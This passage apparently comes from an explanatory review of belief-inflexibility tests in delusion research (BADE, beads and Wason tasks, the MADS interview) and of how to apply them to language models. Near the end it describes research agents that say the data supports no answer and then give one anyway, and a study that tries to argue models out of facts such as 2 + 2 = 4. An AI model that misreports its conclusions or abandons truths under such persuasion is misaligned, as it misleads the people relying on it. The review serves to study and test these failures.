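| Schizophrenia without current delusions, healthy people | 7 | 455 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| Schizophrenia with current delusions, schizophrenia without | 8 | 466 | 0.31 | 0.02 to 0.60 |
| Schizophrenia with current delusions, other psychiatric illness without delusions | 4 | 221 | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.01 |

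The third row is the most informative about delusions, because everyone in it has schizophrenia. It also has the smallest effect, with an interval that almost reaches zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen patient with delusions shows more of the bias than a randomly chosen patient without them about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. So the task can detect a difference between groups, but one person's score is very little evidence of whether they have delusions.

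Liberal acceptance differed more between delusional patients and healthy people (g = 0.79) than the BADE score did. This complicates the interpretation of EII, because a group could get a higher EII mostly by giving some credit to the absurd interpretations, even if nobody in it clung to an interpretation.

Reviewers disagree about how much to trust these figures. NeuRA rates the evidence from this meta-analysis as moderate to high in quality. Samson, Livet and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, graded the same BADE comparisons as poor or poor to moderate, because the samples were small, the estimates were imprecise and the analyses did not account for confounding factors. The lower grade is easier to defend, at least for the comparison that matters most here, because its interval runs from 0.02 to 0.60.

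### Belief updating and conviction

All these comparisons sort people by whether they have delusions. Halverson, Kittleson and colleagues (2026), in *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*, also asked which aspects of a delusion go with which test results. They recruited 75 people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, on average about a month after they had left hospital, and 70 comparison participants. A staff member stayed with each person during the tasks to explain the instructions and check that they were paying attention. On the BADE task, which had six scenarios, the patients had higher EII scores than the comparison participants, and group membership accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores after adjustment for age and sex.

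Halverson and colleagues then ran a factor analysis of 21 measures in the patients alone. It produced four factors: mood, self-reported thinking habits, general cognitive ability, and one they called belief updating. The belief-updating factor consisted mostly of the two BADE scores and a measure of how often people changed their minds in a task similar to the beads task.

Of the four factors, only belief updating was linked to conviction, meaning how firmly patients held their main delusion. The p-value was 0.015 before correcting for the number of tests and 0.060 after, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Mood was strongly linked to how distressing the delusion was and how much time patients spent thinking about it.

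This result fits the idea that the BADE task measures something like resistance to evidence, since conviction is the part of a delusion that evidence should reduce. But the result is marginal and comes from only 75 people, which by some standards is too few for a four-factor analysis. It also didn't extend to conviction about the broader range of unusual ideas on a questionnaire.

As Halverson and colleagues describe it, their EII is the sum of the average absurd rating and the average final lure rating. The other BADE score, positive response bias, is the sum of the lure and true ratings. A person who rates everything highly will therefore score high on both, so the "belief updating" factor could also partly reflect a habit of giving high ratings. Subtracting the true rating from the EII would have offset some of this.

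The factor analysis also placed self-reported belief inflexibility, from a questionnaire about thinking habits, in a different factor from the BADE scores. People who say they find it hard to change their minds are apparently not the same people who fail to lower their ratings of the lures.

### Careless answers

A person who clicks through the scenarios without reading them gets a poor (high) EII, and psychologists increasingly run such tasks online and unsupervised. This alone would only make the scores noisier, but the same person probably also clicks through the questionnaire on unusual beliefs. Most people answer "no" to most of its questions, so random answers look like a tendency towards delusion. Careless people therefore score high on both measures, which creates a correlation unrelated to how people reason.

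A few careless respondents can create a spurious correlation. Suppose that 920 people answer carefully and that their EII is unrelated to their unusual beliefs. Another 82 people answer carelessly and score, on average, two standard deviations higher on both measures. The correlation in the combined sample is about 0.23, which is large enough that a psychologist might well publish it.

Those group sizes come from *Delusion-like beliefs and data quality*, in which Sulik, Ross and colleagues (2023) tested 1,002 people from the general population online. Their preregistered analysis plan covered the BADE task and an animated version of the beads task that they had designed to be harder to misunderstand. The preprint, *Delusional Ideation and Data Quality*, lists four habits that were supposed to predict delusion-like beliefs: jumping to conclusions, over-adjusting to new evidence, the bias against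 disconfirming evidence, and liberal acceptance.

With everyone included, the study reproduced the classic relationships. When Sulik and colleagues removed the 82 people who had failed their checks for carelessness, many of the relationships shrank severely and some disappeared. They conclude that some, but not all, of the well-known links between these biases and delusion-like beliefs might be artefacts of careless responding.

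This criticism applies most directly to online studies of the general public, and it affects how we should read some otherwise clever experiments. It applies less to Halverson and colleagues, whose staff watched people do the tasks, or to Moritz and Woodward, whose patients handled the right answers normally.

In *Impaired belief revision yet intact information seeking in positive schizotypy*, Zhao, Deng and Cannon (2024) tested whether people prone to psychosis cling to a first impression because they stop looking for more information. They showed 175 people blurred pictures of social situations and let them skip the clearer versions. One picture showed a footballer. The false explanations, called lures, were that people were making fun of him or stopping him from starting a fight, but the clear picture showed his teammates celebrating with him. People with more delusion-like experiences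 skipped no more often than others, yet even at the end they rated the lures and the true explanation as about equally plausible.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in using the information, not in seeking it. But careless participants might also rate everything equally. Random yes-or-no answers would also tend to produce high scores on the questionnaire for delusion-like experiences, averaging 6.5, while actual scores ranged from 0 to 13 with a median of 3. The researchers recruited people with a record of paying attention and excluded those who finished too fast or used a single rating throughout, which reduces the problem but may not eliminate it. In Georgiou and colleagues' online sample of 412, the group with the worst BADE scores also had the strongest conspiracy beliefs and did worst on a test of scientific reasoning. Inattention could have contributed to at least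 the poor BADE and reasoning scores.

### Giving the task to a language model

No one seems to have published a study that gave the BADE task itself to a language model. The nearest benchmark is DeReLab, which tests whether models give up a conclusion when new evidence defeats it. We therefore don't know what EII is normal for a model, and the averages for people can't serve as a threshold.

Most of the procedure would work unchanged on a language model. A tester can give the model Jenny's first fact, ask for four ratings from 0 to 10, add the next fact in the same conversation, and put the final numbers into the formula. The tester should write new scenarios, because the published ones may be in the training data and the model's ratings might reflect the memorized answer that Jenny is waiting for Christmas.

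Like a careless participant, a weak model might answer 5 to everything or give random numbers, and its EII would then suggest extreme inflexibility. Asking the same question many times would expose the randomness. Reporting the absurd, lure and true ratings separately would also help, because a model that rates the absurd interpretation at 5 has a different problem from one that rates the exam at 7.

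A tester can also erase a model's first impression by starting a new conversation, which psychologists can't do with a patient. The tester presents the three facts one at a time in the first conversation, asking for ratings after each, and all at once in the second. If the model's final rating for the exam is 7 in the first conversation and 2 in the second, its earlier ratings are probably keeping it from revising. If it gives a 7 in both, it has misunderstood the story rather than failed to revise.

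In the scored scenarios, the facts always end up favouring an interpretation that didn't look best at the start. A model that always dropped its first impression, regardless of the evidence, would therefore score very well. To catch this, a tester would have to add warranted holds, which are scenarios where the evidence continues to support the first impression. For example, Jenny might be unable to fall asleep, keep looking at the clock and have left her revision notes open on the desk. The explanation that she is worried about an exam should then keep its high rating.

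Neutral stories can also miss self-sealing reasoning about a particular subject, which matters more for models than for patients. The patient studies give some support to the idea that delusional people have a general habit of neglecting contrary evidence, but Gemini's trouble with dates seems to have been much narrower. A model like that might handle the evidence in Jenny's story perfectly, and so get a good EII, yet still reject evidence of the current year.

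The task's biggest gap is that it never records why someone discounts a fact. Two respondents might both rate the exam at 7 after hearing about the presents. One may have skimmed the last sentence, while the other explained the evidence away by reasoning that Jenny is thinking about presents to take her mind off the exam.

The standard task stops after the third fact, but a tester could add a fourth to find out whether the model's excuse is self-sealing. A reasoning model often writes its excuse in the chain of thought, so the tester could choose a fact that the excuse doesn't cover, for example that Jenny's school has been closed for a week and she has no exams until spring. If the model then lowers its rating for the exam explanation to 1, it was only slow to give that explanation up. But if it adds a private exam that nobody has mentioned and keeps the rating at 7, it has started to reason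 in a way that further facts may not correct.

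## The beads task and the rule-discovery task: how evidence is gathered

In the BADE task, the tester decides which facts people see and when to stop showing them. Outside the laboratory, people must choose what to check and when to stop. Someone who never makes a check that could reveal a mistake can keep a false belief for years without having to explain anything away. Psychologists use the beads task to study how much evidence people ask for, and a number puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1960 to study which evidence they ask for. Researchers have given language models Wason's puzzle and some tasks closely similar to the beads task.

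### Two jars

The experimenter shows a participant two jars, one with 85 pink beads and 15 green ones, the other with 85 green and 15 pink. The experimenter then hides both jars and shows beads one at a time, apparently from a single jar but in an order fixed beforehand. The participant has to work out which jar the beads are coming from.

The odds start at 1 to 1. A pink bead is 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.67, times as probable if it comes from the mostly pink jar, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on that jar by 5.67 for each pink bead and divides them by 5.67 for each green one. One pink bead gives a probability of 0.85, and two give 0.97. If the third is green, it cancels one of the pink beads and the probability returns to 0.85. Only the lead matters. If d is the number of pink beads minus the number of green ones, then

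P(mostly pink jar) = 1 / [1 + (15/85)^d]

The task therefore has an exact right answer at every step, unlike Jenny's story. Experimenters can make it harder by mixing the jars 60:40. One colour then has to lead by nine beads before the probability passes 0.97.

In one version of the beads task, the experimenter counts how many beads each person draws before deciding. This count, called draws to decision, shows when people stop gathering evidence. In the other version, called graded estimates, everyone sees the same beads and states a probability after each one, which shows how much each bead changes their estimate.

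### Who asks for fewer beads

Huq, Garety and Hemsley brought the task into delusion research in 1988. They tested 15 people with active delusions, 15 patients with other disorders and 15 controls, according to *A Proposed Probabilistic Method for Distinguishing Between Delusions and Other Environmental Judgements*. The people with delusions decided after fewer beads, a tendency now known as jumping to conclusions.

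*Psychosis, Delusions and the "Jumping to Conclusions" Reasoning Bias* (Dudley, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) pooled 55 studies. People with psychosis asked for 1.4 to 1.7 fewer beads than people without it. Between 48% and 60% of people with psychosis decided after one or two beads, compared with about 29% of healthy people. Among people with psychosis, those with current delusions asked for only 0.6 fewer beads than those without.

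Ross, McKay and colleagues (2015), in *Jumping to conclusions about the beads task?*, asked whether people with more delusion-like beliefs draw fewer beads. They obtained the raw data for 38 samples, totaling 2,237 people, and found a correlation of −0.10 (95% interval from −0.17 to −0.03), which accounts for about 1% of the variation. Among the 263 people with current delusions, the correlation was −0.13, but the interval included zero, which Ross and colleagues attributed to the small sample.

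A larger analysis, *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025), covered 42 studies and 7,604 people and found no meaningful relationship between the two, overall or in any subgroup. People with current delusions were still hastier than the general population. Both results can be true if haste is related to having a psychotic illness but not to how many delusion-like beliefs someone holds.

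Patients' siblings also tend to jump to conclusions. *A replication study of JTC bias, genetic liability for psychosis* compared 1,261 patients and 1,282 of their siblings with 1,525 healthy people. The adjusted relative risk of jumping to conclusions was 5.07 for patients and 4.23 for siblings, so delusions alone are unlikely to explain the bias.

### What a small number of draws means

Stopping early may be sensible. Someone who names the jar after one bead is right 85% of the time. Always drawing two beads is no more accurate, because the second either matches the first or leaves a tie. Waiting until one colour leads by two takes 2.7 beads on average and raises accuracy to 97%. Waiting for a lead of three takes 4.2 beads and raises it to 99.5%. Whether the extra beads are worth drawing depends on how much a mistake matters, and experimenters rarely pay people for being right. Dudley and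 colleagues' definition of an extreme response nevertheless includes stopping after two matching beads, when the probability of being right is already 97%.

Patients and healthy volunteers may also be working under different conditions. A patient who wants to get back to the ward, for example, may stop earlier than a student paid by the hour. *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making* notes that only three of the 35 studies in an earlier meta-analysis clearly reported the testing conditions, and only two fully described how they paid participants.

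Some participants misunderstand the task. Someone who thinks the experimenter might switch jars, for instance, has good reason to consider only the latest bead. Ross and colleagues cite evidence from graded estimates that people with delusions misunderstand the task more often than others do, and most of the studies that Dudley and colleagues reviewed included no practice round. Carelessness can also lead to quick decisions, and it weakened the links in Sulik and colleagues' online study.

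The evidence on general ability is mixed. One of the largest studies in Ross and colleagues' analysis found no link between paranoia and jumping to conclusions after adjusting for general cognitive performance, and in Halverson and colleagues' patients, the number of draws before a decision was correlated with general ability. But the study of siblings still found a large difference after accounting for cognitive ability. *A Computational Analysis of Abnormal Belief Updating Processes*, which used a British birth cohort, suggests another possible explanation, "decision noise", meaning randomness in people's choices. It found a strong link between this noise and psychotic experiences, though the cause of the noise is unclear.

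With so many possible causes, a low number of draws says little about how a person reasons.

### The contrary bead

One of the first studies with the beads task found that a contrary bead changed the ratings of people with delusions more than those of other people, and several others replicated this. If people with delusions resist contrary evidence, the bead should change their ratings less. *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis* (Scheunemann, Fischer and Moritz, 2021) describes the result in a version of the task with fish from two lakes. If one lake has 80% red fish and 20% green, and the other has the reverse, then after three red fish in a row the probability of the mostly red lake is 0.985, and a green fish should lower it only to 0.94. After the green fish, patients with schizophrenia raised their rating of the mostly green lake more than healthy people did.

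The table shows how two opposite faults would look with the 85:15 jars. The forgetful respondent halves the weight of all earlier beads whenever a new one arrives. The stubborn respondent gives each new bead half the weight of the one before. (The weights apply to the logarithm of the odds.)

| Beads so far | Bayes' rule | Forgetful | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pink | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 pink | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
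| 3 pink, 1 green | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 3 pink, 2 green | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| 3 pink, 3 green | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

As long as the beads agree, the two respondents give identical answers. A tester has to show contrary beads to tell them apart.

The patients look more like the forgetful respondent. *Attractor like dynamics in belief updating in schizophrenia* fitted several mathematical models to graded estimates from two groups, of 80 and 167 people, which included patients with schizophrenia, other psychiatric patients and healthy people. The best model had a parameter for unstable beliefs, which strengthen too little when the evidence agrees and change too easily when it is surprising. The other psychiatric patients resembled those with schizophrenia while unwell but not after recovering, so the instability may be a feature of acute illness in general.

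Speechley and colleagues proposed another explanation, that evidence stands out too strongly to patients when it matches a hypothesis. Patients in their study rated the two lakes separately, and overreacted to the latest fish only when rating the lake it matched.

Patients with delusions who adjust their beliefs more than healthy people do may not be over-adjusting by the standard of Bayes' rule, because healthy people usually adjust too little, a bias psychologists call conservatism. According to *Who's more Bayesian?*, patients with delusions don't show this bias and can come closer to the right answer. The paper also lists explanations that reflect less well on their reasoning, including poor working memory and a low threshold for switching between beliefs.

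Scheunemann and colleagues looked for over-adjustment outside the jars and lakes. They asked people online to guess ages from photographs, then showed them invented guesses by earlier participants, one at a time. The weight a person gave to each guess was

(new estimate − previous estimate) / (latest advice − previous estimate)

The 80 people with the most psychotic-like experiences gave the latest guess more weight than the 1,107 people with few such experiences, especially when it was far from earlier guesses. Carelessness could also raise this weight, because someone who typed in whatever number appeared would get a weight of 1. However, the researchers had excluded about 11% of participants, mostly for inattention or haste.

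Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal*, people prone to psychosis gave late evidence less weight and held on to their first beliefs. *Neural correlates of uncertainty processing in psychosis spectrum disorder* reports that 19 people with psychosis tended to keep a belief after a large surprise. In both tasks the hidden state could change, so participants had to judge whether a surprise meant a real change or noise. That might explain the difference from the beads task, where the jar stays the same.

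The same patients over-adjust to a fish and under-adjust to the facts about Jenny. Speechley's analysis partly explains this contradiction, because the overreaction concerned the lake that the new fish matched, while the BADE effect mostly concerns interpretations that the new fact doesn't match. But Sanford and colleagues found that severely delusional patients also rated the true interpretation too low, and overreacting to matching evidence should have raised that rating. The contradiction is still not fully explained, so a tester can't assume that an "inflexibility" score on one task would predict the score on the other.

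### Urn tasks for language models

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a task related to the beads task that separately scores how well players gather evidence and how well they use it. A player has four buttons that each show red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the biased button. Presses earn nothing, so they are useful only for the information they provide.

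To separate the two skills, the researchers calculate how often a perfect reasoner would win using the presses the player chose. The sampling loss is the gap between that figure and the best possible win rate, 67.8%. The inference loss is how far the player's actual win rate falls below the perfect reasoner's.

The 46 people in the study won about 61% of their games, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini. When eight models reasoned at greater length, their loss from inference (naming the biased button) fell by 10.9 percentage points on average, but their loss from sampling (choosing which buttons to press) fell by only 3.0. Several then equalled or beat people at inference, but every model chose its presses worse than people did, even though one model wrote more text when choosing a press than when naming the biased button.

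The button game fixes the number of presses, so it can't show whether a model stops too soon. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) looks at stopping in agents that query outside tools. The agents could tell when further queries had become useless, but the smaller open models kept querying. Doubling the budget led some Qwen models to make 61–71% more queries for no gain. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, mainly answered too early. Making the agents act on their own judgement of the evidence raised success. A model's draws to decision therefore depend partly on its budget, and a long search doesn't show that the model is open-minded.

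Graded estimates from models are as inconsistent as those from patients. All the models in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) updated less than Bayes' rule required, though larger models came closer. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a model that updated too much. It started with a strong belief, and combining that belief with new experimental evidence by Bayes' rule gave a probability of 0.74. When the model read the evidence and answered directly, its estimate was 0.51, as if it had started with no belief either way. The two papers used different models and prompts, so neither result shows that language models in general give their prior beliefs too much or too little weight.

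### Wason's number triples

Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. To discover it, they could propose other triples and hear whether each one fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" might test 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" both times, and feel sure. Testing 1, 2, 3 would also get a "yes", which would refute the guess because 1, 2, 3 doesn't fit it.

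Only six people announced the correct rule on their first try. They had proposed 1.79 triples that did not fit their current guess for every one that did, compared with 0.24 for people whose first announcement was wrong.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of this puzzle. Each game starts with a triple that fits the hidden rule and three others. The model states its guess, proposes a triple, is told whether it fits the hidden rule, and repeats this up to 45 times. In one example the starting triple is 12, −36, −36 and the rule is that all the numbers are even. The model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal, tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, and keeps its guess.

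The researchers measure confirmation bias with Wason's ratio of incompatible to compatible tests. They tested eight models, three of them both with and without reasoning, which makes the "eleven models" of the paper. All eleven had ratios below 1, so they mostly proposed triples that fitted their guess. The results for the three Qwen models show what reasoning changed:

| Model | Rules found, no reasoning | Rules found, reasoning | Ratio, no reasoning | Ratio, reasoning |
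|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With reasoning, the models found more rules even though their tests became more one-sided. At a ratio of 0.14, only about one test in eight could contradict a guess that was too narrow. This agrees with the results of the button game, where reasoning helped the models use evidence more than it helped them search for it.

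A compatible test can still be a good one, as Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. If the guess is "at least one odd number" and the rule is "all cube numbers", then 3, 5, 7 fits the guess but gets a "no", which refutes the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. But the test set includes "all cube numbers", "all prime numbers" and "all end with 1", so a good test will sometimes count as biased under the ratio. Even so, models with higher ratios tended to find more rules.

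Two prompts helped, both of which psychologists had designed for people. Under Think-in-Opposites, the model has to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. Under Dual-Goal, triples that fit the rule are called DAX and the others MED, and the model has to find the rule for each. A triple that doesn't fit the model's guess is then a possible example of MED instead of a failed example of the rule.

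Jhaveri and colleagues report that these prompts raised rule discovery from 42% to 56% on average, but according to their detailed results, those averages cover only the six models that reasoned. Across all eleven models, rule discovery rose from about 32% to 39%. In the models that did not reason, Dual-Goal lowered success from 19% to 13%.

The researchers also used distillation, which trains a model to imitate better outputs. They trained models on the tests the models had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, but with the special instructions removed. The trained models found more rules without the prompt. They also did better on the Blicket test, in which a player works out which objects switch on a machine, though not as well as when they got the prompt for that task directly.

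The improvement also carried over to mathematics. When the model answered incorrectly, the researchers told it so and let it try again, up to five times. The trained Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, compared with 33% for the original. The gain for the larger Qwen3-32B was small and could have been due to chance.

This result is the closest to belief revision, but the model was told it was wrong only when it was. Like the BADE task, the experiment would need cases where the model should keep its answer. Here, those would be groundless challenges to correct answers, which would expose a model that gives up any answer when challenged.

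### Research agents and refuting results

AI agents now run scientific investigations, a less artificial setting than number puzzles, in which they have to choose tests and respond to the results. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in the agents' records as hypotheses, tests, evidence, belief updates and so on. In 68% of the records an agent did not use a result it had gathered, and in 71% it never updated a belief. Only 26% contained a revision prompted by a refuting result.

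The agents did not necessarily ignore refutation in the other 74% of runs, because many of those runs may not have produced any. Agents neglected evidence most often (82%) in tasks that mainly required following a procedure, and less often (60%) in tasks that required hypotheses. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

An agent may also change its mind without recording it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a planning agent that spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates. The agent went through the full cycle of hypothesis, test and update when a protocol made it record its hypotheses and tie every change of belief to a piece of evidence. A tester could use this protocol to check whether an agent updates its beliefs.

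*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which the experimenters altered the evidence. They gave agents biological data that supported one answer, then the same data with the key evidence reversed. The agents followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Harmless edits, such as shuffling the order of cells and genes, changed answers no more often than running the agent again. An agent that remembered the real finding from training might have had some reason to distrust the altered data. That justification is weaker in another test, where the experimenters removed the key evidence and some agents reported that the data didn't support an answer, then gave the original one anyway.

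*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 cases in which agents in a simulated household had neglected what they observed. The agents had no strong belief before they acted, but formed a strong and wrong one just after acting, before they saw the result. Seeing the result moved the belief only slightly towards the truth. This is belief inflexibility, but it doesn't require the agent to explain away the evidence.

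### Failing to look and explaining away

Poor evidence seeking is a separate fault from self-sealing reasoning. The model that tested 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6 had not seen any result that contradicted its guess. If it had been told that 2, 4, 6 also fitted the rule, it might have dropped the guess at once. Its reasoning would have become self-sealing only if it had rejected that answer with an excuse, such as faulty feedback, that it could also use to reject the next contradicting result.

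The experiments support this separation. Longer reasoning improved the use of evidence far more than the search for it. In Halverson and colleagues' patients, the number of draws before a decision was not part of the belief-updating factor. Ward and Garety likewise treat jumping to conclusions as a bias in gathering data, and they describe belief flexibility as a more complex ability to step back from a belief after forming it.

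Self-sealing reasoning can still cause a poor search. Testing a belief is pointless if no result could change it. The man who thinks the flat next door has been made to look empty to put him off his guard has no reason to knock. An observer who sees only that he doesn't knock can't tell him from someone who never thought of knocking.

To find out whether a model searches badly for evidence or dismisses it, a tester can let the model choose its own tests, then give it the result of a test it avoided. If the model then revises its belief, it was only searching badly. If it dismisses the result, the tester can ask what result would lead it to revise its belief, and offer to run that test.

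## The clinical interview on whether a belief could be mistaken

Clinicians already ask people with delusions how a result that contradicted their belief would affect them. The Maudsley Assessment of Delusions Schedule (MADS) is an interview about a person's main delusion. Researchers measure how flexible the belief is by combining two MADS questions with one from a separate interview. These questions are about something the person really believes, unlike the tasks about Jenny's insomnia and the jars of beads.

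### The three questions

Suppose the man who is sure that his neighbours listen through the wall cites a clicking noise at night as evidence. The interviewer discusses this evidence with him and asks whether it is at all possible that he is mistaken. The interviewer then describes an event that would contradict the belief, such as the landlord unlocking the flat next door to show a home that has obviously been empty for a year, and asks how he would react. Finally, the interviewer asks him what else could cause the clicking. A trial protocol, *Testing the combination of Feeling Safe and peer counselling*, words this question as "Can you think of any other explanations for what you have described?" and invites even very unlikely ones.

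Researchers usually score each answer as flexible or inflexible. In *Targeting reasoning biases in delusions*, Waller, Freeman and colleagues (2011) counted a reaction to the imagined event as flexible if the person would become less sure of the delusion or drop it, and as inflexible if the person would ignore the event or deny that it was relevant. They replaced the yes-or-no answer to the question about being mistaken with a scale from 0 to 100, and also counted how many other explanations each person gave.

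This scoring discards the reason a person gives for keeping a belief, which matters most for measuring self-sealing reasoning. If the man says the landlord must be helping the neighbours, he gets the same score as someone who says he would believe it anyway. Only the man has given an excuse that could also explain away the next piece of evidence, so a tester has to keep the answers as well as the scores.

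The questions also differ in difficulty. The man only has to step back from his belief for a moment to admit that he could be mistaken, but to explain the clicking differently he has to come up with another explanation and keep both in mind. Ward and Garety report that answers to the three questions tend to correlate, though only about a quarter of people with delusions can offer another explanation.

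### Admitting a mistake and changing one's mind

*Inflexibility in Reasoning* (Zhu, Kwok and colleagues, 2021) put the questions to people with delusions, people with depression and healthy people in Hong Kong. Those without delusions talked about how they interpreted a recent event that had upset them. One healthy participant thought a renovation worker had been irresponsible. The table shows how many people in each group gave an inflexible answer.

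| Question | Delusions | Depression | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could you be mistaken? | 32 of 56 (57%) | 29 of 57 (51%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| How would you react to this contradiction? | 46 of 56 (82%) | 33 of 56 (59%) | 11 of 29 (38%) |
| Is there another explanation? | 36 of 56 (64%) | 27 of 56 (48%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |

The groups did not differ significantly in whether they accepted that they could be mistaken (p = 0.07), but they differed clearly in how they reacted to a contradiction. Of the people with delusions, 24 accepted that they could be mistaken and only 10 reacted flexibly. At least 14 therefore accepted that they could be mistaken but then rejected evidence against their belief.

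The same people also did the BADE task, and the groups did not differ on it. People with delusions lowered their ratings of the lures by an average of 23 points out of 100, and healthy people by 22. Perhaps the patients resisted evidence against their delusions in a way that neutral stories could not reveal. But the BADE effect is small in most studies, and a comparison of 45 patients with 30 healthy people could easily miss it. The interview also has a problem, because a belief about a persecutor is probably harder to contradict than a complaint about a builder.

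Zhu, Sun and So (2018), in *Associations between belief inflexibility and dimensions of delusions*, earlier pooled 16 studies with a total of 1,065 people. Some of the studies used interviews and others used tasks. They report the results as Hedges' g. The last column shows these as approximate correlations, assuming two groups of equal size.

| Aspect of the delusion | Hedges' g | Approximate correlation |
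|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Preoccupation | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Distress | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Overall severity | 0.45 | 0.22 |

Inflexible people were more convinced of their delusions but only slightly more distressed by them. The link between inflexibility and overall severity did not differ significantly between interviews and tasks, but with so few studies, the comparison could have missed a real difference.

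The link with conviction is also partly circular, because someone who is 100% sure of a belief can hardly say that it might be mistaken. Samson and colleagues warn that this kind of overlap between questions inflates the effects in studies that use the MADS. In Halverson and colleagues' factor analysis, the item about being mistaken loaded only weakly.

People can also learn to give a more flexible answer. Waller and colleagues gave 13 patients a 90-minute computer course on the dangers of jumping to conclusions. Right after the course, the patients thought it more likely that they were mistaken (p = 0.02), but the evidence that their conviction fell was weaker (p = 0.08). The therapist who gave the course also did the assessments, and there was no control group, so the patients may partly have learned which answer the therapist hoped to hear.

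### Do delusions respond to evidence?

Many philosophers think that a belief must by definition respond to evidence, since otherwise it would be more like something a person imagines. On this view, if delusions don't respond to evidence, they are not beliefs. Lisa Bortolotti instead starts from the claim that delusions are beliefs, and concludes that beliefs don't have to respond to evidence.

In *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015) describe a woman who was convinced that a man loved her and meant to propose. He told her on the phone that he didn't love her and could barely remember who she was, but she remained convinced. They point out that superstitious and prejudiced beliefs can be just as stubborn, and that we still call them beliefs.

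Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, rejects the assumption both sides share. Flores argues that people with delusions have the capacity to respond rationally to evidence, but other factors mask it, just as a runner who can run 10 kilometres in under 40 minutes may fail to do so when tired or injured. These factors include strange experiences that keep supporting the delusion, a wish to keep believing it, and biases in reasoning.

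J.K., a patient who believed that she was dead, could feel her heart beating and inferred that a heartbeat was no evidence of life in her case. She agreed that other people would feel nothing if they were dead. Flores points out that she tried to fit the evidence in with her belief rather than ignoring it. Her reasoning was still self-sealing, because she could dismiss any other bodily sensation in the same way.

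The other patient, LU, had seen her grandmother's body. When interviewers asked how she knew her grandmother was dead, LU said her grandmother's eyes were closed and she wasn't moving. LU conceded that she herself was moving and talking, and became less sure that she was dead. The delusion was gone within a week. Flores takes this as a response to evidence, but most delusions pass eventually, and LU's might have passed without the conversation.

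Flores's theory risks becoming self-sealing too. No patient could count against it if those who revise a delusion are taken to have the capacity to respond to evidence, and those who don't are taken to have the same capacity in masked form. Flores reduces this risk by naming the factors that mask the capacity and citing treatments that should weaken them. Therapy in which patients examine the evidence for their delusions helps, but its effects are mostly small to medium.

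Bortolotti and Miyazono accept that conviction sometimes falls after reflection or a challenge, and Flores accepts that patients usually fail to revise their delusions. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a capacity for revision that people seldom use is enough to make something a belief. A tester doesn't have to settle that, but should take from Flores that one inflexible answer doesn't prove a belief is beyond correction.

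Bortolotti (2024), in *Revisiting delusions to demystify human agency*, proposes that people call someone's belief delusional when it seems to them implausible, unshakeable, and central to that person's identity. This creates another problem for testers, because the verdict depends partly on who is judging. An interviewer who is wrong about the facts will score a justified refusal to give up a belief as inflexible.

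### The questions for a model

Suppose a model insists that the year is 2024 and has dismissed a news article from 2025 as a forgery. Its main evidence is that it knows of nothing that happened after 2024. The three questions could then look like this:

| Question | Flexible answer | Self-sealed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it at all possible that you are mistaken about the year? | Yes, my information could be out of date. | In theory, but all the evidence for a later year has been fake. |
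| Suppose you searched the web and found several newspapers from 2025. How would you react? | I would conclude that it is probably 2025. | I would conclude that the search results were fake too. |
| Could anything else explain why you know of nothing after 2024? | My training data may have ended then. | No, and anyone who suggests that is trying to trick me. |

The self-sealed answer about being mistaken begins by admitting the possibility, so a yes-or-no score would count it as flexible. The answer about the search is more revealing, because the model uses its excuse to dismiss evidence it hasn't yet seen. The tester should then ask about hypothetical evidence from an unrelated source, such as the clock of the computer the model runs on. A model that would accept the clock as evidence distrusts web pages but not everything, which is a much smaller problem.

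A model may also offer alternative explanations that do not challenge its belief, for example that little had been written about the end of 2024 when it was trained. The tester should count only explanations that allow the year to be later than 2024.

### What models admit

Models readily admit that they could be mistaken, even about arithmetic. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk 16 models out of five well-established facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat. They appealed to friendship and trust instead of offering evidence against the facts. They also argued that a model only repeats its training data and can't check its own reasoning. Once a model conceded this, they argued that it had no grounds for rejecting any particular claim.

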